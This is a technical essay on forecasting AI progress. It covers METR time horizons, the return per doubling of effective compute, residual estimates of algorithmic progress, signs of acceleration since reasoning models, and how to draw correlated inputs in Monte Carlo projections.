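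Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, but his illustrative charts use invented data. Ord finds it plausible that the cost of the best performance on METR's tasks has been growing exponentially, and agrees that the key question is whether it grows faster than the horizon. If both triple each year, the cost of AI labour relative to human labour stays the same.

The computation needed for a given result also falls over time. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of the research-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that result in December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so Epoch AI puts the cost saving at about threefold. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Counting tokens alone therefore leaves out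 part of what developers have gained.

#### Time horizons without written reasoning

A study from June 2026 measured the time horizons of models that couldn't write out their reasoning. These horizons doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for agents with full tools, so growth counted in doublings was roughly half as fast. Over three years, the slower trend multiplies the horizon by about 8 and the faster one by about 65.

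The comparison separates what models can work out internally from what they achieve with written steps and tools. Internal ability is also growing exponentially, so longer answers can't explain the whole trend. Epoch AI makes a similar observation in its reply to Ord, and adds that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to drive this internal improvement.

But the other half of the growth has causes besides more answer-time computation. The agents had tools as well as written reasoning, and running a program or reading an error message can help even when a model writes little. Models also had to learn to use long reasoning well, largely through reinforcement learning. If neither the training nor the longer answers would have helped much alone, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. Even without written reasoning, answer-time computation increases with model size, because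 a larger model does more arithmetic for every token.

To separate these effects, researchers would have to run the same models on the same tasks, first with tools but little reasoning, then with long reasoning but no tools. They would also need versions of each model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, which usually only the developers can supply.

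## Does the return stay the same from one model generation to the next?

Nobody has shown that the return stays the same between generations. The main argument for a constant return is that compute and the time horizon have both grown steadily, but a changing return could have produced the same growth. Within model families, the return seems to fall at the largest sizes. Yet the best models have improved faster since 2024, which suggests a rising return unless the faster improvement comes from better algorithms, uncounted compute or the choice of benchmarks.

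### The argument from steady growth

Whitfill and colleagues start from the observation that the time horizon and OpenAI's total compute for research and development, including training runs and experiments, each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. They estimated the compute from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into operations, they made some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how busy they were and what they cost.

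They add three assumptions. The horizon depends only on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C) as before. Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of growth, in which E is the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as k × E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it because the easiest ideas go first. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means

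growth of log A = (λ/β) × growth of log E

At today's pace this takes a matter of months. The last assumption is that developers split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Training compute, experiment compute and the total then all grow at the same rate, and

growth of log Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of log total compute

Horizon growth and compute growth are constant by observation, and λ/β is constant by assumption. The elasticity ε must therefore be constant too.

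Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute quadruples each year, or doubles twice, this ratio implies that algorithms add 1.9 doublings a year, close to the 1.8 that they inferred from the growth of the horizon. This is only a loose check, because the estimate treats both researchers and compute as inputs.

### How a falling return could hide in a straight line

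The observed trend determines only the product of the elasticity and the growth of effective compute. If training compute quadruples every year and the horizon doubles every seven months throughout, each row of the table produces the same trend.

| Elasticity | Algorithmic progress needed each year |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.8× |
| 0.50 | 2.7× |
| 0.40 | 4.9× |
| 0.30 | 13× |

METR would have measured the same horizons if the elasticity had halved from 0.60 to 0.30 while algorithmic progress sped up from 1.8× to 13× a year. The argument excludes this possibility only because its equation for algorithms has them improving at a steady rate. Direct estimates of algorithmic progress are too imprecise to test it, since the updated interval for language models runs from 1.5× to 64× a year.

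Algorithmic progress could well have sped up. The equation leaves out the number of researchers, which is fine as long as that number grows steadily. OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown about 1.6-fold a year. But AI systems that do research add to the workforce much faster than hiring does, and Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude this case.

The assumption that training and experiment compute grow in fixed proportion also matters. Suppose total compute quadruples each year and training starts with a tenth of it, but training compute grows one doubling a year more slowly than experiment compute. With λ/β at 0.95, effective compute grows by 3.1 doublings a year, compared with 3.9 under fixed proportions. Someone who assumed fixed proportions would conclude that the elasticity had dropped by a fifth, even though it hadn't changed. OpenAI made this kind of change between GPT-4.5 and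 GPT-5, when the final training run shrank and the research budget grew.

### A fit that lets the return fall

A constant elasticity also predicts a straight line within each model family, on logarithmic axes. The lines for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 bend slightly downwards at the top, even after the correction for compute-optimality. As a robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that can bend:

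log Y = constant + b × (X^ρ − 1) / ρ

X is the adjusted compute, and each combination of family and benchmark has its own constant. The elasticity at any point is b × X^ρ. As ρ approaches zero, the curve becomes the straight line of the main analysis. If ρ is negative, the elasticity falls as compute grows. At a ρ of −0.05, for example, each doubling of compute would lower the elasticity by 3.4 percent, and ten doublings would lower it by 29 percent.

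The estimate of ρ was negative. Adding the extra parameter raised the share of variation explained from 94.9 to 97.2 percent, nearly halving what the straight line had left unexplained.

That is a sizeable improvement, but a more flexible curve always fits at least as well, and this one was fitted to the same 30 points from two families. Whitfill and colleagues call it weak evidence. The bend also depends on which version of the Chinchilla law is used for the correction. The more credible refit stretches the last step of the Llama 3.1 family more than the first, which would make the bend sharper. The Llama models' falling returns on the ECI are consistent with the bend, but they come partly from the same models.

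A bend in the curve within model families has two possible explanations. Capability may flatten as effective compute grows, whatever the recipe, so that each new generation gains less per doubling. Or each recipe may flatten at its own largest sizes, perhaps because all sizes share one data set, and the flattening would not carry over to the next recipe. Researchers need to compare old and new recipes at the same training compute to tell which explanation is right.

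### Improvements that save more compute at larger scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* retrains models of different designs and uses fitted exponents to compare how much each design's loss falls per doubling of training compute.

| Design | Exponent | Cut in reducible loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 4.5% |
| Early-style Transformer | 0.089 | 6.0% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 6.2% |

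The move from LSTMs to early-style Transformers raised the return by about a third. Later changes to the Transformer barely affected it, so the return has been nearly constant since 2017, at least in these small models.

Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's compute saving grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as its training compute rose from about 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. With the fitted exponents, every tenfold increase in its training compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4.

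#### Why effective compute then has no single value

Suppose an old recipe gains 2 points on some index per doubling of training compute and a new one gains 3, and both score 100 at the starting point.

| Doublings of training compute | Old recipe | New recipe | Doublings the old recipe needs to match the new | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1× |
| 4 | 108 | 112 | 6 | 4× |
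| 8 | 116 | 124 | 12 | 16× |
| 12 | 124 | 136 | 18 | 64× |

Here the efficiency multiplier A depends on C, so the starting equation Y = F(A × C) no longer separates A from C. If the lines were parallel, the last column would have the same value, A, in every row.

Suppose a developer already using the new recipe goes from 4 to 8 doublings of compute and gains 12 points. Measured against the old recipe, the developer added four doublings of compute and two of algorithmic efficiency (from 4× to 16×), each worth 2 points. Measured against the new recipe, algorithms didn't improve, and the four doublings of compute added 3 points each. Both accounts are correct, but a forecaster who takes algorithmic progress from the first and the return per doubling from the second gets six doublings at 3 points each, or 18 points, which is 50% more than the true gain.

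The same problem affects real estimates of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so yearly progress relative to that baseline is zero.

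The effect of a change can depend on scale without permanently changing the slope, as with the switch from Kaplan's advice on splitting compute to Chinchilla's. With the published 2022 constants, the paper's formula gives almost no saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two recommendations nearly coincide, but a 1.8-fold saving at 10²¹ and about a 7-fold saving at 10²³. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, and nobody knows how many did.

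#### The 88 percent share

To explain progress up to 2023, the researchers extrapolated their trend lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model that year. At that scale, they estimated gains of 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7× from adopting Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6× from everything else they counted. Together these multiply to about 3,360×, and the first two account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale.

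If this is right, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from scaling up. A developer who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only about 20× in a decade, or 1.3× to 1.4× a year, compared with 2.1× a year for one who kept up with the typical budget.

The weak point is the extrapolation. Anson Ho objected that the curves stretch across five orders of magnitude. He was referring to an earlier version that went to 10²³ FLOP, but the current version still goes nearly as far. The researchers tested how much this matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, with the curves fixed at the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year over 11 years. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case.

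A more basic doubt is whether the LSTMs were scaled well, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. If better settings exist for large LSTMs, the true lines are closer to parallel. Partway along the extrapolation, at 2017 compute levels, the fitted lines give Transformers a 77-fold advantage. This is somewhat reassuring, because Ho and colleagues had attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

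### The faster trend since 2024

The horizon has grown faster since 2023, so one of the two observations behind the constancy argument no longer holds. Epoch AI finds a similar change in the ECI, where the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested whether such a break is real. It fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each data set and scored them on how well they predicted later models' results. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as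 well, so the data support a speed-up but don't establish its exact shape.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that progress on the ECI accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that progress on the time horizon accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024.

The scores fit the earlier date better. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus 126.5 in February 2024, so the best models hardly improved in almost a year. By February 2025 the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, had reached 137.6, 11 points higher than a year earlier. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's line of smaller models, had reached 135.8 by then. The average gain of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models therefore combines a period of almost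 no improvement with one in which they improved almost as fast as reasoning models. The older scores are uncertain by several points, so the best models may have improved somewhat during the first period.

#### Four readings of the break

Suppose that before the break effective compute doubled twice a year, once through compute and once through algorithms, and each doubling added 3 points. That gives the 6 points a year. Any of the following changes would explain a rise to 14 points a year.

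| Reading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Higher return | 3 points per doubling | 7 points per doubling |
| Faster algorithmic progress | 2× a year | about 13× a year |
| Uncounted compute | Compute grows 2× a year | All relevant compute grows about 13× a year |
| Benchmarks suited to reasoning | General ability rises 6 points a year | General ability still rises 6 points a year |

A higher return is the only one of these explanations that contradicts a constant factor, and it has the least direct support. To confirm it, researchers would need a family of reasoning models with known training compute whose scores rose by about 7 points per doubling. The available pairs of models show only a single jump in score. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and R1, which adds reasoning training to the same base model, scores 139.7. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B shows a similar gain, from 139.0 for the ordinary version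 of July 2025 to 144.8 for the reasoning version. A single jump of about 6 points can't explain a faster rise that has lasted two years. Repeated improvements to reasoning training could, but they would count as algorithmic progress or as extra compute for reinforcement learning.

Non-reasoning models improved quickly during 2024, which suggests that methods or data were improving more generally. Developers may also have trained some of these models on text written by reasoning models. Epoch AI says that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, because developers expanded reinforcement learning, answer-time computation and written reasoning within the same few months.

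Uncounted compute certainly contributed, because reasoning models write longer answers, which raises their ECI scores. Models' time horizons without written reasoning grew more slowly, which fits this explanation, but they still grew exponentially.

Results from WeirdML suggest that the choice of benchmarks matters. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on it, and a single straight line was the best fit across all models. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI's analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

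### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed that growth was exponential. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025 and put its inflection point, after which growth slows, at June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve, as they acknowledge. They fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to their logarithms. In a fit to the horizons themselves, a half-hour error on GPT-5 counts heavily, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds hardly counts. Neither curve was tested on models left out of the fit.

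Later models have exceeded this forecast. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR had measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so the forecast's ceiling was between three and five hours. METR's newer task suite gives longer horizons, by about 50% for GPT-5, but that difference is far too small to account for GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon.

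Their second model treats capability as a product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve over time. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. The record scores of autumn 2026 are therefore the forecast's first real test, and they show no levelling off.

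Ge and colleagues model capability against time and leave compute out, so even a correct forecast of a plateau wouldn't have shown that the return per doubling of compute was falling. They attribute the slowdown in base models to the prohibitive cost of further scaling, which means slower growth in compute.

Their idea of stacked technologies can still reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. If each technology runs into its own limits, the return within one family will fall, as the concave fit suggests. But progress across generations can stay steady or even speed up if developers introduce new technologies often enough. A forecaster who relies on the trend across generations is then assuming that new technologies will keep arriving at the same pace.

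### Scores in late 2026

The latest models score above even the faster trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write is higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra has about the same score.

A straight line through Epoch AI's scores for the 13 reasoning models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026 rises by 14.2 points a year and reaches about 168 in early November 2026. None of the 13 was more than about 2 points from the line, but Fable 5.2 is 6 points above it. Part of this gap may come from Epoch AI's change to a Bayesian fit that month, which could have changed the spacing of the scale.

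Progress was also uneven. No model released in July beat the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June, but by November the best score had risen by more than 11 points. Two exceptional models after a slow summer are too few to establish a new slope.

A constant return could be consistent with them. At 3 points per doubling, 6 extra points take two extra doublings of effective compute, so a training run four times larger than the trend implied would be enough. The supply of chips has not suddenly jumped by that much. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But a company can enlarge one training run much faster than the industry grows by giving that run a bigger share of its chips.

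Google gave an explanation of this kind for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored above the steady trend on its internal capability index. It credited the score to more compute and more organisational investment, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google also reported no significant end-to-end acceleration in AI research and development, a headline finding of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). On the ECI, Argon scored 166, about a point below where the same line stood in mid-October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

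A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). These systems help to design architectures, adjust settings and generate training data. Such gains count as algorithmic progress in the decomposition, whereas the October explanation points mainly to compute. Both explanations can be true, and neither requires a higher return per doubling. But the argument that the elasticity must be constant assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so it fails if self-improvement is important.

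The new records may also overstate the gain in useful ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade was 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2's, though the two are level on the index. The return in index points could therefore hold steady from one generation to the next while the return in useful work changes.

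## How does an error in the return carry into projected doubling times?

A forecaster can use the wrong return and still project the right doubling time. If they use the same wrong return to calculate past algorithmic progress and to project a future in which compute growth and algorithmic progress continue at their past rates, the two errors cancel. The errors don't cancel if compute growth changes but algorithmic progress doesn't, or if the figure for algorithmic progress comes from another source. The examples below start from a time horizon that doubles every seven months and training compute that quadruples every year.

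### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Researchers can estimate training compute but have no comparable way to measure improvements in algorithms, so they often calculate algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of the capability gain that compute doesn't explain. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output left after accounting for capital and labour.

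Write h for the yearly doublings of the time horizon, c for those of training compute and a for those of algorithmic efficiency. The decomposition then becomes

h = ε × (c + a)

and solving for a gives the residual formula:

a = h / ε − c

A seven-month doubling time means h = 12/7, or about 1.71, and fourfold compute growth means c = 2.

| Return ε | Doublings of effective compute a year (h/ε) | Left for algorithms (a) | Algorithmic progress a year |
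|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.71 | 3.71 | 13× |
| 0.454 | 3.78 | 1.78 | 3.4× |
| 0.7 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.4× |

The lower the return, the faster algorithms must have improved to produce the same trend. At a return of 0.86, compute accounts for the whole trend, and at any higher return, algorithms would have to be getting worse.

The residual also depends on what counts as compute. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, engineers have to work hard to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and training runs spread over more of them. If a company uses the same share of its chips' capacity every year, this work is counted as compute growth, and the residual doesn't include it as software progress.

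Ho and colleagues calculated a residual for their capability index. They replaced ε with k, the index's slope against compute within three Llama families.

| Family that supplied k | k | Yearly index gain at fixed compute | Algorithmic progress a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

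The gain at fixed compute is the total yearly gain minus k times the growth of compute on a natural-log scale. All three rows fit a total gain of about 0.61 units a year and compute growth of 1.75, or about 5.8-fold a year, so the difference between 4× and 20× comes only from k.

A lower k attributes more of the gain to algorithms and makes each unit of that gain equivalent to more compute. Algorithmic progress is e raised to the power of the algorithmic gain divided by k, and this exponent rises from 1.3 with Llama 2 to about 3.3 with Llama 3.1. With an exponent this large, even rounding k changes the estimate noticeably. A k of 0.120 gives 28× a year and a k of 0.125 gives about 25×, which Ho and colleagues would round to 20×.

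### Why the interval is lopsided

Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2× to 37×. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the return is in the denominator. The table raises and lowers the return by equal amounts.

| Return ε | Yearly doublings from algorithms | Algorithmic progress a year |
|---|---|---|
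| 0.254 | 4.75 | 27× |
| 0.354 | 2.84 | 7.2× |
| 0.454 | 1.78 | 3.4× |
| 0.554 | 1.09 | 2.1× |
| 0.654 | 0.62 | 1.5× |

Lowering the return by 0.2 adds almost 3 doublings, while raising it by 0.2 removes only 1.2. Converting doublings into a yearly multiple increases this asymmetry, so the lower return raises the estimate eightfold, while the higher return cuts it by a little more than half.

Whitfill and colleagues resampled METR's data 10,000 times, keeping each horizon paired with its compute estimate, and combined each resample with an elasticity drawn at random from a normal distribution. That distribution is symmetric, but the upper end of the resulting interval is almost four times as far from the central estimate as the lower end, even on a logarithmic scale.

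The mean is a poor summary of such a skewed distribution. The five yearly multiples in the table average 8.2×, but the middle one is 3.4×. A forecaster who uses the mean of the draws would assume much faster algorithmic progress than the central return implies.

### Four forecasts from the same starting point

The table gives the projected doubling time of the horizon in months. Here and below, halving compute growth means cutting it from two doublings a year to one.

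| Forecast | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.454 | ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes, algorithmic progress is the residual | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithmic progress stays at the residual | 8.5 | 9.5 | 11.8 |
| Compute growth continues, algorithmic progress is set at 3× a year | 11.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Compute growth halves and algorithmic progress halves with it | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

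#### Nothing changes

Putting the residual back into the decomposition gives

future h = ε × (c + h/ε − c) = h

When a forecaster splits the trend into compute and algorithms and then continues both, the return drops out, along with any error in c. The result is the same as extrapolating the trend directly, so the split neither adds information nor makes the forecast worse.

#### Compute growth halves and algorithms keep improving

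If compute growth falls from c to c′ while algorithmic progress stays at its old value, then

future h = h − ε × (c − c′)

Here c − c′ is one doubling a year, so future h is 1.71 − ε and the doubling time is 12/(1.71 − ε) months.

A higher return now lengthens the projected doubling time, because it implies that compute was responsible for more of the past trend. Compute's share is 35 percent at a return of 0.3, 53 percent at 0.454 and 82 percent at 0.7, and halving compute growth removes half of that share.

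An error in the return has a fairly mild effect on the projected doubling time, because the past trend still determines most of it. The return more than doubles from the first column to the last, but the doubling time rises by only 39 percent. The return matters more when compute growth is cut further. If compute stopped growing altogether, the doubling times would be 10.8, 14.9 and 38 months.

The estimate of past compute growth matters less. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though this spending covers more than training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold a year for the training compute of the largest models. At a return of 0.454, halving compute growth gives a projected doubling time of 8.9 months if past growth was threefold and 10.1 months if it was fivefold, compared with 9.5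 months in the table.

#### Algorithmic progress comes from another source

Many forecasters take a figure for algorithmic progress from the literature instead of calculating the residual. At threefold a year, a is log₂ 3, or 1.58, and

future h = ε × (2 + 1.58) = 3.58 × ε

The doubling time is now inversely proportional to the return, so an error in the return shifts the doubling time by the same factor. The direction of the effect also reverses, because a higher return now gives a faster forecast. Over four years, the horizon would grow 20-fold at a return of 0.3 and about 1,050-fold at 0.7. When compute growth halves and algorithmic progress is the residual, it would grow 50-fold at 0.3 and 17-fold at 0.7.

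Estimates of effective compute growth often combine independent figures. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites fourfold yearly growth in compute and about sixfold in algorithmic efficiency. These multiply to 24×, but the paper adopts a more conservative 10×. At a return of 0.454, the horizon would double every 5.8 months with 24× growth and every 8.0 months with 10×.

A forecaster can check such inputs against past trends. If compute quadrupled and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a return of 0.3 implies that the horizon doubled every 11.2 months, but it actually doubled every 7. Matching that rate requires a return of 0.48. Given the observed growth in compute and in the horizon, an independent estimate of algorithmic progress implies a value for the return, so the forecaster shouldn't choose the two separately.

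#### Algorithms slow down with compute

If algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, then a = r × c, where r is a constant, and

h = ε × (1 + r) × c

and the ratio of future to past horizon growth is simply c′/c. Halving compute growth doubles the doubling time to 14 months, whatever the return.

Allowing for human researchers changes the answer only slightly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as depending on staff as well as experiments, and assume staff keeps growing at its old rate. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent rather than 50 percent, so the doubling time would be 12.7 months.

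The error cancels only if r comes from the same past trend. A return of 0.3 then implies an r of 1.86, while a return of 0.7 implies 0.22. Whitfill and colleagues cite an outside estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's r. If a forecaster fixes r at that value instead, the three doubling times become 20.5, 13.6 and 8.8 months.

The projected doubling time can depend more on what drives algorithmic progress than on the return. With compute growth halved and a return of 0.454, the doubling time is 9.5 months if algorithms keep improving at the old rate and 14 months if their progress slows along with compute growth. That difference of 4.5 months is larger than the 3.3-month difference between the doubling times for the lowest and highest returns in the second row of the table.

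### Drawing the return and algorithmic progress together

Forecasters usually handle several uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn values. A simulation that draws the return and algorithmic progress independently will often combine values that contradict the past trend.

The next table shows the doubling time in months after compute growth halves, for every combination of the three returns and the three residuals. Only the values in bold pair a return with its own residual.

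| | Algorithms 13× a year | Algorithms 3.4× a year | Algorithms 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | **8.5** | 14.4 | 27.6 |
| ε = 0.454 | 5.6 | **9.5** | 18.2 |
| ε = 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.2 | **11.8** |

The consistent pairs give projected doubling times of 8.5 to 11.8 months, while all nine combinations give 3.6 to 27.6 months. If compute growth doesn't change, every consistent pair gives 7 months, and the nine combinations range from 3 to 16.

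The general rule comes from taking logarithms of the decomposition:

variance of log h = variance of log ε + variance of log(c + a) + 2 × their covariance

Suppose both terms have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a natural-log scale. If they are independent, log h has a standard deviation of 0.42, so one standard deviation either side of 7 months is 4.6 to 10.7 months. If their correlation is −0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.13 and the range narrows to 6.1 to 8.0 months.

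Regressions that estimate both quantities from the same dataset produce this negative correlation too. Whitfill's analysis of selection bias in the 2024 language-model study shows that if the estimated return to data is too high by some amount, the estimated yearly gain from methods is too low by that amount times the yearly growth of log data.

His formulas imply that the total yearly fall in log loss is correct even though both parts are wrong. This bias therefore doesn't affect a forecast that assumes the same data growth as before. Drawing separately from the two error ranges would discard the relationship that protects the forecast.

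#### A procedure

For the time horizon, a forecaster can keep the inputs consistent as follows:

1. Resample the models in METR's data and estimate horizon growth and compute growth from each resample.
2. Draw a return from the estimates for model families, which come from different models.
3. Calculate algorithmic progress from the residual formula and keep it paired with the return that produced it.
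4. Apply the future scenario to the whole set of values.

Whitfill and colleagues already carry out the first three steps to get their interval for algorithmic progress, which is 2× to 37×. Combining that published interval with new draws of the return would be a mistake.

A forecaster can then weight the draws using independent evidence on algorithmic progress. Anson Ho's best guess, in his essay for Epoch AI, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. On a seven-month trend, a return of 0.7 implies progress of only 1.4× a year, so a forecaster who shares Ho's view would give that draw little weight. On the faster trend since 2023, the same return implies about 4×, well inside his interval.

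#### When inputs are independent

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) drew six inputs 200,000 times to study whether AI research could accelerate itself with no added compute or human labour. He drew the inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. This is reasonable for one important input, how fast AI becomes cheaper to run, because he estimates it mainly from the prices of open-weight models, without using the return of the time horizon.

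Two other inputs, the growth of the horizon and the share of that growth due to software, are more closely linked. He takes the growth from METR's faster trend since 2023, but sets the software share at 0.46 from the work of Whitfill and colleagues on the older, seven-month trend. By the residual formula, the software share is 1 − ε × c/h. With a return of 0.454 and fourfold compute growth, the share is 0.47 on the older trend but 0.67 on the faster one.

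Drawing horizon growth and the software share independently makes the spread in software's contribution too small, because that contribution is their product and the two rise together. Over Tadepalli's range for horizon growth, the contribution varies 1.5-fold if the share is fixed and 1.8-fold if the return and compute growth are fixed instead. The understated spread probably has little effect on his main result, since knowing either input exactly would remove at most about 1 percent of the uncertainty in that result.

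Joint draws don't remove uncertainty about the trend itself. He reports that METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. If nothing changes, a simulation should return roughly that interval.

### Uncertainty about the shape of the curve

The cancellation also assumes a constant return. If the return falls as effective compute grows, even a forecast with unchanged inputs will be wrong.

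Suppose the return is 0.454 today and falls by 3.4 percent with each doubling of effective compute, as in the falling-return curve described earlier with ρ at −0.05. Effective compute doubles 3.78 times a year, so after three years it has doubled 11.3 times and the return is 0.31. The horizon's doubling time has lengthened from 7 to 10.4 months. Over the three years, the horizon grows 19-fold, compared with 35-fold under a constant return.

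The forecaster's curve for the return also has to fit past horizon growth. If the return was already falling while the horizon grew steadily, algorithmic progress must have been speeding up. The horizon could stay on its old trend if that acceleration continues, but its growth slows, as in the example, if algorithmic progress stays at today's rate. A forecaster running a simulation should therefore recalculate past algorithmic progress for each sampled curve and state which rate of future progress they assume.

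A changing return matters most when compute growth slows. When Whitfill and colleagues repeated their forecast with the falling return they had fitted to Llama and Qwen models, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. They treat the delay calculated with a constant return as a lower bound if returns are falling and an upper bound if returns are rising.

A forecaster can include this uncertainty by refitting the curve to resampled model families and drawing its level and bend together. Two families are too few to determine the bend, so the simulation should also include a straight line and perhaps a curve that steepens. Where newer methods save more compute at larger scale, algorithmic progress also depends on compute, so no single residual will fit a future with different compute growth.

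### Estimates that do not need the return

Researchers can also measure algorithmic progress without estimating the return, by tracking how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed score. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a composite benchmark, Scher identified the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time.

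The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average across score levels was about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method on their index, using bands of capability 0.3 units wide. Their ten results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They trusted these results less than their family estimates because each line was based on few models. The bands also overlap, so the ten results provide less evidence than ten independent measurements would.

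Cunningham and colleagues report a lower figure, with the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss falling 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This figure is for a small model and leaves out post-training.

The table lists these alongside the estimates that depend on the return. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals, one is the spread of results and one is a personal judgement.

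| Estimate | Algorithmic progress a year | Range | Uses a return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-2's loss | 2.5× | Not given | No |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 language-model study | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Yes, estimated jointly |
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues, capability index | 6× | 1× to 50× | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues, fixed capability | 10× | 2× to 400× | No |
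| MIRI, fixed score | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× | No |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports that estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3× to 60× per year. If compute quadruples each year and each doubling of effective compute yields 0.454 doublings of the time horizon, going from the lowest estimate to the highest would shorten the horizon's doubling time from 7.4 months to 3.3.

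#### Biases of fixed-score estimates

Fixed-score estimates measure catch-up, and distillation can make catch-up faster than progress at the frontier. Newer models may also do better because their developers trained them for similar tests or let them write longer answers. Most of Scher's compute figures cover only pretraining.

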